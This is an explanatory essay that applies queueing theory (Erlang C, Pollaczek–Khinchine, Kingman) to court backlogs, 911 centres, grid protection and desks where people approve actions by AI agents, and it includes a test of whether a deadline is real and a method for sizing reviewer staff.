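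By either count the courts are completing more cases than they receive, but a person whose case begins now still faces a wait of about three years because of the backlog left from the years of overload. If filings rose to match completions, the backlog would stop shrinking and the wait would stay at about three years. The overload ended in fiscal 2025, though someone who looked only at the wait would conclude that it continues. An inherited backlog justifies hiring extra capacity only until the backlog is gone.

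The cumulative chart gives a similar result. If judges had taken cases in order, at the end of September 2026 they would have been reaching those filed in about August 2023. In practice, some people wait far longer, partly because judges hear detained people's cases sooner. TRAC has reported that asylum applicants in the backlog wait an average of 1,764 days for their hearing, and EOIR's calendar already runs into fiscal 2030.

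Meanwhile the average age of a pending case rose from 571 days in July 2024 to 940 in July 2026, according to TRAC figures that Soto quotes. New cases had kept the average low during the surge, and when filings collapsed, there were fewer of them to offset the aging cases from the surge, so the rise doesn't mean the courts were falling further behind. If judges had taken cases strictly in order of arrival, the average age would have been only about two years, so they must have passed over many of the older cases.

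### The dispute over faster completions

EOIR attributed its higher output in 2025 to new policies, including an expanded fast-track docket and the repeal of more than 20 policies that it said had no legal basis or discouraged timely decisions. Critics attribute much of the later increase to scheduling. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026) describes "mega" hearings, days on which one judge has more than 50 cases. The courts held over 1,300 of these in June 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. Notice of hearings fell from about six months to, often, little more than one month.

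These figures come from Mobile Pathways, a nonprofit that supplies court data to immigrants and their lawyers. It also found that the share of people who miss their hearings rose from 20% in January 2025 to 40% in June 2026. A judge can order an absent person deported within minutes, and any asylum claim almost always lapses. Mobile Pathways argues that such a schedule prevents people from having their cases heard. EOIR replies that judges are resolving cases faster but still fairly and lawfully, and that delay harms people with valid claims. Arthur, now at the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors stricter immigration laws, defends the quick hearings as a better use of judges' time but worries about exhausted judges and the denial of due process.

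TRAC's monthly data show that the rise in closures between March and June 2026 came entirely from removal orders against people who were absent. Courts closed 86,481 cases in March and 100,773 in June. Judges issued 60,878 removal orders in March, 53% of them against absent people, and 78,882 in June, 68% of them against absent people. Without these orders, about 32,000 in March and 54,000 in June, closures fell from about 54,000 to 47,000. So whether the courts got faster depends on whether an order against someone who never appeared counts as a decided case. TRAC notes that the absence rate reached 73% earlier in fiscal 2025 and was also higher in the last months of the Biden administration.

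Courts can also finish cases quickly by dropping them. Arthur criticizes the Biden administration for closing, dismissing or terminating nearly a million cases, and the Migration Policy Institute's *Breaking the Cycle of Dysfunction at the U.S. Immigration Courts* argues that this use of discretion reshuffled cases without resolving them. Dismissals and terminations still made up 27% of initial decisions in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By either route, completions can rise without judges hearing more evidence.

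Faster decisions have also moved part of the backlog to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the judges' rulings. In fiscal 2026 the board received 169,538 appeals and completed 46,374, which Soto says is the most it has completed in two decades. Starting from 202,819 pending appeals, the backlog formula gives 325,983 at the end of the year, and the actual number was 325,774. Soto quotes lawyers who estimate that an appeal takes two to three years. That roughly fits the appeals the board is deciding now, because if it takes them in order of arrival, it has reached those filed about three years ago. At the current rate, an appeal filed at the end of September 2026 would wait 325,774 / 46,374, or about seven years.

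## Why waits grow long before capacity runs out

The immigration courts' backlog grew in years when more cases arrived than judges could decide. But queues also form when there are enough reviewers for the average load, and waits become long well before reviewers are busy all the time.

Suppose one reviewer gets six requests an hour and each takes six minutes. That is 36 minutes of work an hour, so utilization is 0.6. If the requests arrive ten minutes apart, none of them waits. If all six arrive at 10:00, they wait 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 minutes, or 15 on average, and the reviewer has nothing to do from 10:36 to 11:00. Uneven handling times also cause waits. If the requests arrive ten minutes apart but the first takes 26 minutes and the other five take two minutes each, the second request waits 16 minutes and the third waits eight.

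The reviewer has 24 free minutes in every version of that hour, but a free minute at 10:50 can't shorten a wait at 10:20. In *Queues and You*, a talk for software engineers, Poole simulates a server that is busy 80% of the time. A queue forms when either arrivals or service times vary, but not when both are regular.

### The wait for a single reviewer

The simplest model of this kind is called M/M/1. The 1 stands for a single reviewer, and each M means "memoryless". Requests arrive at random, so the chance of a new one in the next minute is the same whether the last came a moment ago or an hour ago. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short cases and a few long ones. With an average of six minutes, about one request in twelve takes more than 15. The mean waiting time is

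D = S × ρ/(1 − ρ),

where D is the mean waiting time, S is the mean handling time and ρ is utilization.

| Utilization | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Mean wait if a request takes 6 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's utilization from 90% to 95% adds about 6% to their work but more than doubles the wait for a review. Turnaround, which is the wait plus the handling time S, equals S/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilization. It therefore doubles whenever idle time halves, as Poole advises engineers.

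Longer handling time increases the wait in two ways, directly and by raising utilization. If a reviewer at 90% utilization starts taking 6.3 minutes per request instead of 6, utilization rises to 94.5% and the mean wait doubles from 54 minutes to 108. Users would be right to say that the desk had become much slower, even though each decision would take only 18 seconds longer.

### Uneven cases and bunched arrivals

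Real handling times need not be exponential. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930 and Aleksandr Khinchin recast two years later, gives the mean wait for any distribution of handling times, provided that requests still arrive at random:

D = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + Vs)/2.

Vs, the squared coefficient of variation, measures how much handling times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean. If every request takes equally long, Vs is 0 and the wait is half that of the M/M/1 queue. If handling times are exponential, Vs is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier M/M/1 formula.

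The lecture slides Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System* derive the formula in a few steps. A new request has to wait for the reviewer to finish the open case, which takes R minutes on average (counting zero when the reviewer is free), and then for every case already in line. By Little's law the line holds λD cases on average, and each takes S minutes. With one reviewer λS equals ρ, so

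D = R + λD × S = R + ρD, and therefore D = R/(1 − ρ).

The reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time. When a request arrives while the reviewer is busy, the open case has S(1 + Vs)/2 minutes left on average. So R = ρS(1 + Vs)/2, which gives the formula.

When handling times vary, the open case has more than S/2 left on average, because a new request is more likely to arrive during a long case than a short one. Suppose nine requests in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 42, so that the average is still six. The reviewer spends 70% of busy time on the 42-minute requests, which have 21 minutes left on average when a new request arrives, and 30% on the two-minute requests, which have one minute left on average. The overall average time left is therefore 15 minutes, compared with three if every request took exactly six. Here Vs is 4, and at 90% utilization the mean wait is 135 minutes,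 compared with 27 for uniform six-minute requests.

In the early 1960s John Kingman extended the analysis to arrivals that are more or less regular than random ones. His approximation is

D ≈ S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Va + Vs)/2,

where Va is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. It is 0 for evenly spaced requests, 1 for random ones and more than 1 for requests that come in bunches. The approximation is most accurate near full utilization. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, present the wait as a product of congestion, variability and handling time, and count the repair of faulty AI drafts as a source of variability.

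Kingman's approximation assumes that each gap between requests is independent of the one before, which is not true if, say, agents always send requests in bundles of five. For a single reviewer, one can treat each bundle as one 30-minute case and use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. Long and short requests partly cancel out within a bundle, so Vs falls from 1 to 0.2. At 90% utilization, with bundles arriving at random, a bundle waits 30 × 9 × 0.6 = 162 minutes. Each request then waits another 12 minutes on average while the reviewer handles those ahead of it in the bundle. The mean wait is 174 minutes instead of 54, even though the reviewer has no more work.

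### Six, seven or eight reviewers

Most desks have several reviewers who share a queue. For these, one can use Erlang's waiting-time formula, now called Erlang C. It assumes random arrivals, exponential handling times and applicants who never give up. To apply it to the approval desk, treat the 360 usable minutes as the whole working day, with every reviewer present and all 400 requests arriving at random during that time. The arrival rate is then 1.11 requests a minute, and the work arriving would keep

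a = λS = 1.11 × 6 ≈ 6.67

reviewers busy. With n reviewers, utilization is a/n. Six reviewers are too few, so no stable wait exists for them.

With at least seven, the first step is to find how often all of them are busy. Herzog, in *Proof of the Erlang C formula*, does this by balancing arrivals against departures. Over a long period, the number of requests at the desk goes up from k − 1 to k as often as it comes back down. While some reviewers are free, this makes k requests a/k times as likely as k − 1. The relative likelihoods of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are therefore 1, a, a²/2, a³/6 and, in general, aᵏ/k!. Once all n reviewers are busy, each extra request in line is ρ times as likely as the one before, and adding up all these cases gives

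B = (aⁿ/n!) / (1 − ρ).

Write A for the sum of the likelihoods from 0 to n − 1, when at least one reviewer is free. The probability that a new request has to wait is

P = B / (A + B),

and the mean wait, counting requests that do not wait at all, is

D = P × S / (n(1 − ρ)).

With seven reviewers, utilization is 6.67/7 = 0.952, and

A = 1 + 6.67 + 22.2 + 49.4 + 82.3 + 109.7 + 121.9 ≈ 393

B = 116.1 / 0.0476 ≈ 2,439

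P = 2,439 / (393 + 2,439) ≈ 0.861

D = 0.861 × 6 / (7 × 0.0476) ≈ 15.5 minutes.

With eight, A is about 509 and B about 581, so P is 0.533 and the mean wait is 2.4 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Capacity per day | Utilization | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 360 | 1.11 | eventually all | no stable value | eventually all |
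| 7 | 420 | 0.95 | 86% | 15.5 minutes | 16% |
| 8 | 480 | 0.83 | 53% | 2.4 minutes | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The last column uses the fact that, among requests that have to wait, waiting times are themselves exponential in this model.

These figures apply to a desk that has already cleared its backlog. They include only reviewers on duty, so the total staff must be larger to cover absences. They also depend on how much handling times vary. The Technion slides approximate the wait with several reviewers by multiplying the Erlang C wait by (Va + Vs)/2. For the mixture of two-minute and 42-minute requests, this raises the mean wait to about 39 minutes with seven reviewers and six minutes with eight.

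### Why a shared queue is faster

Because the seven reviewers share one queue, they wait for work less often and requests wait less for them. If each reviewer had a separate queue and a seventh of the requests, each would be an M/M/1 queue at 95.2% utilization, where ρ/(1 − ρ) is 20, and the mean wait would be 120 minutes instead of 15.5. With eight reviewers, the mean wait would be 30 minutes with separate queues and 2.4 with a shared one.

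Separate queues waste capacity because one reviewer can be idle while requests pile up for another (Mathijsen, 2017, *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*). If arrivals are Poisson and service times are exponential, combining n separate queues cuts the mean wait by more than a factor of n, according to Technion's slides *Stochastic Markovian Service Station in Steady State*. The slides include a 2007 New York Times article about Whole Foods stores in Manhattan, where a single line for all the registers could be 50 people deep and still move faster than most lines of ten.

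A larger team shortens waits in the same way. A desk with 70 reviewers and 4,000 requests a day has the same 95% utilization as the desk with seven, but its mean wait is about a minute. So a utilization that works well at a large call center can cause long waits in a small team of specialists. Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling*, proved general limits on how fast queues grow as utilization approaches 1, for any number of servers. They note that the 1/(1 − ρ) rule can greatly overestimate the queue at a large desk where customers seldom have to wait.

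Waits grow when reviewers specialize, because they can no longer all draw from one queue. If four of the seven reviewers may approve only payments and the other three only deletions, the desk has two smaller queues. Even if the work is split in exact proportion to the number of reviewers, the mean wait is about 28 minutes for payments and 38 for deletions, roughly double the wait in the shared queue. About a dozen more payment requests a day would overload the payment reviewers, even if deletion requests fell by the same number. Training one reviewer to handle both kinds would help. Code review has the same problem when only a few people know the code.

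Sometimes separate queues are better, because in a shared queue a two-minute decision may have to wait for several 42-minute ones to finish. *One at a Time?* (2026), a study of how emergency physicians choose patients, cites earlier work by Saghafian and colleagues in which a separate fast track let patients with minor problems see a provider sooner.

People may also work differently when they share a queue. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) studied a California emergency department where waiting patients had been kept in a common pool. In August 2008, part of the department began assigning each patient to a physician on arrival. In the paper's published version, which compares the change with a control group, the average stay fell by 17% and the average wait by 9%, although the arithmetic of pooling alone would have made waits longer. Song and colleagues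 suggest that physicians with their own patients had more reason to keep them moving, while those drawing on the pool could slow down near the end of a shift and leave new arrivals to others.

That result comes from one hospital, where physicians look after several patients at once and can shorten a stay by chasing a test result or freeing a bed. A reviewer who makes one six-minute decision at a time has less opportunity to speed up the work. Still, the Erlang C comparison assumes that reviewers work equally fast with pooled and separate queues, and a manager who pools queues should check whether they do.

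### Telling variability from overload

At a desk with enough capacity, the queue empties from time to time. It would be empty about 18% of the time with seven reviewers on duty and about 56% of the time with eight. At an overloaded desk, an empty queue becomes rare as the backlog grows.

Waits also rise and fall without a lasting trend, though it can take weeks of records to see this. Someone who looked only at a run of busy days could easily mistake it for the start of an overload. Seven reviewers can decide only 20 more requests a day than arrive, so they need about three days to clear a backlog of 60 left by such a run. Eight reviewers would clear it in less than a day.

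The length of a wait is also a clue to its cause. Random variation alone would produce a mean wait of five working days at the seven-person desk only if utilization were about 99.95%, which leaves spare capacity for one extra request every five days. A week's wait for a six-minute decision therefore suggests another cause, such as overload or an inherited backlog. Variation can explain much longer waits when the work is slower. If a single specialist averages a week per case and is busy 95% of the time, the M/M/1 formula gives a mean wait of 19 weeks.

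When there is enough capacity on average, a small addition of staff has a large effect. The eighth reviewer raises capacity by 14% and cuts the mean wait by about 85%. With a backlog of 2,000 requests, the wait would not drop immediately. Adding a seventh reviewer to the original six would end the overload, but clearing the backlog would take 2,000/20 = 100 working days, or 25 with eight reviewers. *Understanding Waiting Lists Pressures* (Fong, Mushtaq and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), finding that small adjustments can keep a stable list short, while a list far from its target needs exceptional measures.

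Uneven flow does not show that capacity is adequate, because an overloaded hospital can have uneven flow too. HSJ (2003), a magazine for British health managers, reported that the NHS Modernisation Agency blamed hospital delays on inconsistent throughput rather than a basic lack of capacity. The wait for lung cancer treatment at one hospital trust ranged from less than a week to 120 days, and daily discharges at another hospital ranged from fewer than 20 to more than 90. Patients admitted on a Tuesday stayed two days less on average than those admitted on a Friday. This variation is a good reason to look for delays that better scheduling could remove, but ruling out a lack of capacity also requires comparing arrivals with capacity.

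### The cost of full utilization

Managers are often penalized for failing to keep staff or operating rooms close to 100% busy, according to Fong and colleagues, even though short waits require some idle time. At the approval desk, eight reviewers have 2,880 usable minutes a day and 2,400 minutes of work. A manager who sees 480 idle minutes might remove one reviewer, which leaves 120 idle minutes and raises the mean wait from 2.4 to 15.5 minutes. Removing a second reviewer leaves too little time for the work, so the queue grows every day. Users complain that people are too slow, although a decision still takes six minutes.

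A review desk needs more idle time when its cases can't wait long. Fong and colleagues cite 60% utilization as standard for ambulances in New Zealand, which have to reach some patients within minutes, and a recommendation to keep hospital bed occupancy below 85%. Reviewers can spend some of their idle time on training or paperwork that they can put aside when a request arrives.

Where long waits do little harm, utilization can be much closer to 100%. Findlay notes in *If you plan capacity without allowing for variation, disaster will follow* that the waiting list for routine surgery will shrink if capacity is only slightly above average demand. Surgeons can take patients from the list in quiet weeks, so they have little idle time. A surgeon who treats only urgent cancer patients cannot keep them waiting for a quiet week, and so needs enough capacity for most weeks, not just the average one.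 At the approval desk, requests to delete old log files could wait for a quiet day, but the train ticket could not.

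## Testing whether the deadline is real

How much idle time a desk needs depends on how long its cases can wait. Users have every reason to call their own requests urgent, so a manager needs a way to check. Five questions, in this order, make a workable test:

1. What happens, and when, if nobody decides?
2. Who set the time limit, and can they move it?
3. Can the desk hold the case safely, or undo the action later?
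4. What is the human minimum?
5. Does the limit apply to all cases or only to a few?

It saves effort to check first whether a late decision has any consequences. If it has none, there is no need to find out how fast a reviewer could have made the decision.

A real deadline has an event and a date. "The fare expires at noon" has both, while "the project will suffer" is vague about the event and has no date. The decision usually has to come some time before the event, because the action itself takes time:

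latest decision = time of the harm − time the action needs to take effect.

If a supplier will stop deliveries on Friday unless it is paid, and a bank transfer takes two days, reviewers have until Wednesday to approve the payment. A deadline can be real even when its date is uncertain. If a server will run out of disk space in two to six weeks, a careful review team would plan for two.

Some time limits come from physics, some from laws and contracts, and some from managers. No one can negotiate more time to respond to a short circuit, but a manager can change a four-hour target to eight hours. Administrative deadlines, such as the date by which a regulator should finish reviewing a new drug, bind the agency until someone with authority changes them.

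A desk can also gain time by holding a case until someone decides, or by letting the agent act first and having a reviewer check while the action can still be undone. If a large file transfer looks like theft, software can pause it at once and a reviewer can decide an hour later whether to release it. If deleted log files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, or about 21 working days, reviewers could check deletions afterwards even with a wait of 5.6 days. But at the overloaded approval desk the wait grows by a ninth of a day each day, so after about 140 working days the checks would start to come too late to restore the files.

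If an alert reaches a free reviewer within a minute and a proper review takes six minutes, the human minimum is seven minutes during opening hours. At night, it also includes the wait for the desk to open. It therefore helps to calculate the minimum twice, once for the present schedule and once assuming a reviewer is on duty whenever a case arrives. Only a deadline shorter than the second figure is impossible for human reviewers to meet under any schedule.

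Finally, a deadline that applies to only a few cases may not require extra staff. Suppose 20 of the 400 daily requests need an answer within half an hour. Reviewing them takes 120 of the desk's 2,160 available minutes, and with six reviewers busy on six-minute cases, one comes free about every minute. If reviewers took those 20 first, the desk could meet their deadlines even while overloaded, though the other 380 requests would bear all the delay.

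### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts, each with a different remedy.

| Request | Limit | If the answer is late | Human minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power after a short circuit | 20 seconds | equipment burns out | 7 minutes | latency constraint |
| Pay an invoice | 2 working days | a discount lapses | 7 minutes | capacity shortfall |
| Rebook a canceled flight at night | 30 minutes | the last seats go | 7 minutes with a night reviewer | question of price |
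| Delete old log files | 4 hours | nothing in particular | 7 minutes | preference |

Doubling the number of reviewers would not change the seven minutes for the short circuit. A person who did nothing but watch for that alert might press a button within 20 seconds, but only if someone had already decided that the answer is always yes, in which case a circuit breaker can apply the rule.

The invoice takes seven minutes to review and is due within two working days, so people are easily fast enough. It misses its deadline because of the 5.6-day queue. If the discount is 2% on $10,000, each late payment costs $200. Two late payments a day cost $400, while another reviewer at $40 an hour costs about $267 for a 400-minute day.

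Flights are harder to judge. The desk is closed from 16:40 to 9:00, or 16 hours and 20 minutes. If two flights need rebooking in that time, a night reviewer would have 12 minutes of work. At $40 an hour, the shift would cost about $653, or $327 per flight. That is worth paying if a late answer would strand someone important abroad, but not if they would only lose a window seat. A reviewer on call at home would be cheaper and might still answer within half an hour. This differs from a capacity shortfall only in degree, since any desk with short waits pays for some idle time.

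A preference can also be worth money. If 500 requests are waiting and the old log files behind each one cost $1 a day to store, the delay costs $500 a day, and the manager can weigh that against a reviewer's pay. But the answer never becomes useless, so there is no reason to conclude that people can't give it in time.

### Deadlines shorter than a second

Electricity grids have deadlines that nobody disputes. A short circuit near a power station prevents the generator from sending out all its power, but the turbine keeps driving it, so its rotor speeds up. Protective relays detect the fault and trigger circuit breakers to disconnect the damaged line. If the breakers open too late, the generator falls out of step with the rest of the grid.

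*Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, defines the critical fault clearing time as the longest a disturbance can last without the system losing stability. European rules require operators to clear a fault in less than this time if it could destabilize a wide area. A typical standard value is 150 milliseconds, which is less time than a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

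People still decide what the relays should do, but they decide beforehand. ENTSO-E describes studies done one month to ten years ahead, usually by specialists outside the control room. The specialists simulate faults at critical points, work out how long the grid could withstand each one, and use the results to choose the protection. Engineers can therefore spend weeks on a decision that equipment will carry out in a fraction of a second.

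Equipment that acts without human approval can act wrongly. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, explains that adding a second protection system makes an uncleared fault less likely but makes it more likely that a breaker disconnects healthy equipment. A latency constraint rules out asking a person at the time, but it doesn't show that the automatic decision will be good.

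The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 unfolded more slowly, but still too fast for grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to many interacting factors that caused voltage to rise rapidly and generators to disconnect in a cascade. ENTSO-E (2026) lists shunt reactors, devices that can lower voltage, among the causes because operating them by hand took time. Many reactors were available but disconnected, some since a period of low voltage minutes earlier, and according to Power Magazine the operators did not have time to reconnect them. The whole cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation.

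Speed alone would not have prevented the Iberian blackout. The timeline in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* shows that automatic systems started cutting off customers to save the grid. This failed because the problem was excess voltage, which cutting off customers could not fix.

Cars provide a more familiar case. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety agency, requires new cars to brake by themselves if a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked. Suppose a car is traveling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 meters a second, when a pedestrian steps out 40 meters ahead. If the brakes slow it by 8 meters per second every second, it needs

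22.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 31 meters

to stop. That leaves nine meters, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds. The collision is 1.8 seconds away, but a driver who takes one second to react has already missed the deadline for avoiding it. A second driver in the passenger seat would not help.

The braking rule also has a legal deadline, which the regulator can extend, unlike the time a driver has to avoid a crash. Major carmakers have to comply by September 2029, but on November 24, 2026 the agency proposed to give them until September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speeds and in low light.

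### Emergency calls

Emergency call centers also have limits of seconds, but people can meet them. The standard from NENA, the US National Emergency Number Association, says centers must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20, as quoted in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. The time is counted from when a call arrives until the caller and the operator can talk. A free operator can pick up well within that time, so the human minimum is no obstacle. The difficulty is keeping operators free, which means paying people to wait for calls.

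The Los Angeles police report *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) uses a calculator based on Erlang's formulas to estimate that 332 emergency calls an hour require 100 operators over each 24 hours. The report does not give the length of a call. If calls averaged two minutes, they would keep 11 operators busy. Under the Erlang C formula, 16 would need to be on duty to meet the standard, and those 16 would be idle about 30% of the time.

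Los Angeles has far fewer operators than the estimate calls for. The police compared three August days in 2024 with the same dates in 2025, after hiring more staff.

| Date | Operators, 2024 | Operators, 2025 | Answered within 15 seconds, 2024 | Answered within 15 seconds, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 4 | 24 | 34 | 45.3% | 64.5% |
| August 14 | 27 | 28 | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| August 31 | 25 | 32 | 47.9% | 52.4% |

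On August 4 there were ten more operators, and the result improved a lot. On August 14 there was only one more operator but 479 more calls, and the result got worse. Three pairs of days are thin evidence, and operators on the non-emergency line also helped with 911 calls. Still, one would expect this pattern from a capacity shortfall. In 2024 the department answered 2.4 million of the 2.9 million calls it received, and many of the other callers presumably hung up.

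The shortage can't end quickly because the department had 92 vacancies in October 2025 and a new operator takes about a year to train. The department tells operators on the non-emergency line to take any waiting 911 call first. This is an easy way to keep existing staff available for urgent calls, but non-emergency callers wait longer.

The 15-second limit is a convention. A person who has stopped breathing has a real deadline, but nothing special happens to callers in general at the sixteenth second. San Francisco aimed to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds until January 2019, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *911 Call Volume and Response*. NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reports that few centers seem able to meet the association's standard for answering and processing calls, and that no scientific evidence shows the standard's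 specific times to be vital. A general limit is useful because nobody can know each caller's deadline when the phone rings, but for the same reason, a 16-second wait should not be treated as a disaster.

An average answering time below 15 seconds can also hide failures, because more than one caller in ten may still wait longer than that. Atlanta cut its average from more than 24 seconds in 2023 to just over ten in 2025, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025) reports that the city still missed the standard.

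### Approvals that must follow one another

Human speed can matter even when no case ever waits. Suppose an agent has to make 100 changes to a database and can choose each one only after seeing the effect of the last. If a reviewer takes six minutes to approve each change, the approvals take

100 × 6 = 600 minutes = 10 hours.

A hundred reviewers would take just as long, because there is only one request to review at a time. If the changes were independent, ten reviewers could approve them all in an hour.

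Most jobs are somewhere in between. For N requests, n reviewers and a handling time of S, the approvals take at least as long as the larger of

N × S / n and k × S,

where k is the number of requests in the longest chain. If the 100 changes form ten separate chains of ten, ten reviewers need an hour, and an eleventh cannot shorten it.

A queue adds more delay to a chain of approvals than to a single one, because the agent has to rejoin it at every step. With seven reviewers on duty and no old backlog, the mean wait at the approval desk is 15.5 minutes and each review takes 6 minutes, so the 100 approvals take about 2,150 minutes. With eight reviewers, the mean wait is 2.4 minutes and the total is about 840. The eighth reviewer therefore saves almost 22 hours. Only 600 minutes of either total are due to the speed of human judgment.

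If the agent could make all 100 changes in five minutes by itself, its users would be right that people are the slow part, but the job might still meet its deadline. Ten hours of approvals fit easily within a week. They don't fit within a single day, because the desk is open for only 400 minutes. If the limit is eight hours, even adding a night shift wouldn't help, because the approvals take ten.

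The remedy for a long chain is to ask for approval less often. A reviewer could spend half an hour on a plan that lists which settings the agent may change and by how much, and the agent would stop only if it needed to exceed those limits. Or the agent could ask for approval after every tenth change, which reduces the review to an hour if each check still takes six minutes. Either way, the agent can make more mistakes before a person sees them, so this works best when someone can restore the database.

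### Comparing the wait with the time to undo

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a way to build part of this test into the software that controls AI agents. SARC checks an agent's actions before, during and after they happen, and refers some of them to a person. Each rule that refers actions to a person must include a "reversibility window", the time within which someone can undo the action without the harm building up. The designer then uses Erlang C to estimate the mean wait for a reviewer. If the wait is longer than the window, human review is currently too slow for that kind of action.

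Besanson's remedies are to add reviewers, change the rule that selects cases, block the action, or refuse it automatically when nobody answers in time. One suggested change is to tighten the rule so that cases reach people earlier, but Besanson notes that this also sends them more cases, so it could make the queue longer. Automatic refusal is the required fallback because, if silence counted as approval, human oversight would disappear whenever reviewers were busiest.

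In Besanson's main example, an agent needs a manager's approval before placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more. The manager has 600 seconds to give it, after which the software rejects the order.

Comparing the window with the mean wait is a useful first check, but it is too lenient. Suppose every request at the approval desk had a ten-minute limit. Seven reviewers would fail the check with a mean wait of 15.5 minutes, and eight would pass with 2.4. But handling takes six minutes, so a reviewer has to start within four. By Erlang C, about 22% of requests wait longer than four minutes with eight reviewers, 7% with nine and 2% with ten. These figures ignore refusals, which would shorten the queue a little. Ten reviewers would each be idle for a third of the time, so meeting the limit is partly a question of staffing cost.

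The reversibility window is also a poor choice of clock here, because it suits actions the agent has already taken. Nobody has to undo a purchase order that has not gone out, so the limit should depend on how long the purchase can wait. The company in the example chooses the 600 seconds itself, after consulting its lawyers and the managers concerned. An order for office furniture could probably wait until the next day, but it might be refused under a ten-minute limit just because the manager was at lunch.

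Refusing by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. It works for most purchases but would be disastrous for a protective relay. Whoever writes such a rule therefore needs to work out what happens if nobody decides, as well as estimate the wait. Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, so the results don't show how quickly real managers would respond.

### The argument that institutions cannot keep pace

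Some writers expect the problem to spread from reviewers to whole societies. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They say AI systems could come to contribute more to progress than all human researchers, even if AI improved at half its current rate. The AI systems' research output could then grow by the equivalent of another millionfold increase in human researchers within ten years. Physical industry could also speed up, because people are the main bottleneck there too.

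MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid change to bring many challenges that interact in confusing ways. They argue that people can't leave all of these to future AI systems, and that preparation should start now because the time for careful thought may be short. If a century of change happened in ten years, a law that took two years to pass would see as much change along the way as a law that takes 20 years today.

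Part of this is a claim about volume. Suppose a regulator reviews 50 new products a year and has the capacity for 60. At ten times the pace, it would receive 500 a year, about 8.3 times its capacity, and its backlog would grow by 440 a year. This is a capacity shortfall, because no single review would have to be faster than before. The regulator would need to expand its capacity to match or receive fewer cases, and finding the experts might be very hard.

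Other decisions require steps that each depend on the one before. A safety rule, for example, might need a trial, a draft, a consultation and a vote. Ten such steps of three months each would take 30 months, and adding officials would not shorten them. A harm that arrives after 12 months would come before the procedure finished, but people might still be able to act in time, because legislatures choose many of their own steps and can pass emergency laws in days. A fair test compares the deadline with the fastest procedure that people would accept for a decision of that importance. Some steps take a fixed time under any procedure, such as watching patients for two years to see whether a treatment harms them.

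MacAskill and Moorhouse also want institutions that can handle challenges nobody has thought of yet. This is largely a matter of money, since it means paying experts to stay available when they may have nothing to do for years, much as cities pay emergency operators to wait for calls.

The test cannot yet show whether their warning that the time to prepare may be short describes a real deadline, because the warning does not tie a particular harm to a particular date. It would still be wrong to dismiss it as a preference, given how serious the consequences could be. A deadline can be real even if its date is uncertain, as with the server that is running out of disk space. Applying the test would require taking the challenges one at a time and estimating when each decision would lose its value.

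The case for preparing early does not depend on that estimate alone. Grid engineers meet a 150-millisecond deadline by deciding in advance how to respond, and governments could do the same for some of the changes AI might bring. But engineers know what a short circuit looks like, while MacAskill and Moorhouse stress how hard it is to tell beforehand which challenges will matter most. Rules written in advance will miss some of them. For those, being able to pause a development safely while people decide would help more than speeding up the decision.

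## Working out how many reviewers are needed

When the deadline test shows a shortage of capacity, a manager has to work out how many reviewers would end it. The desk needs enough capacity for the cases that arrive, some spare capacity because they arrive unevenly, and temporary capacity for the backlog. Calculating the backlog separately helps because it is a fixed amount of work, while new cases keep arriving every day.

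The approval desk has enough work to keep 6.67 reviewers busy. If one request in ten comes back for another three minutes of work, the load rises to exactly 7, and seven reviewers would have no spare capacity. The calculations below leave out these returns and use six minutes per request.

### Sizing for a promise

A good mean wait can hide many late starts, so suppose the desk promises to start on 90% of requests within four minutes. Under the Erlang C model, once the desk has cleared its backlog,

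share of requests that wait longer than t = P × e^(−(n − a)t/S),

where P is again the probability of having to wait, n the number of reviewers on duty, a the load and S the mean handling time. With eight reviewers this is 0.533 × e^(−1.33 × 4/6), or about 22%.

| Reviewers on duty | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 4 minutes | Reviewers' idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15.5 minutes | 69% | 5% |
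| 8 | 2.4 minutes | 22% | 17% |
| 9 | 48 seconds | 6.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 19 seconds | 1.9% | 33% |

The desk needs nine reviewers to keep its promise, or ten if it promises 98%. It may need more if handling times vary more than assumed in the model.

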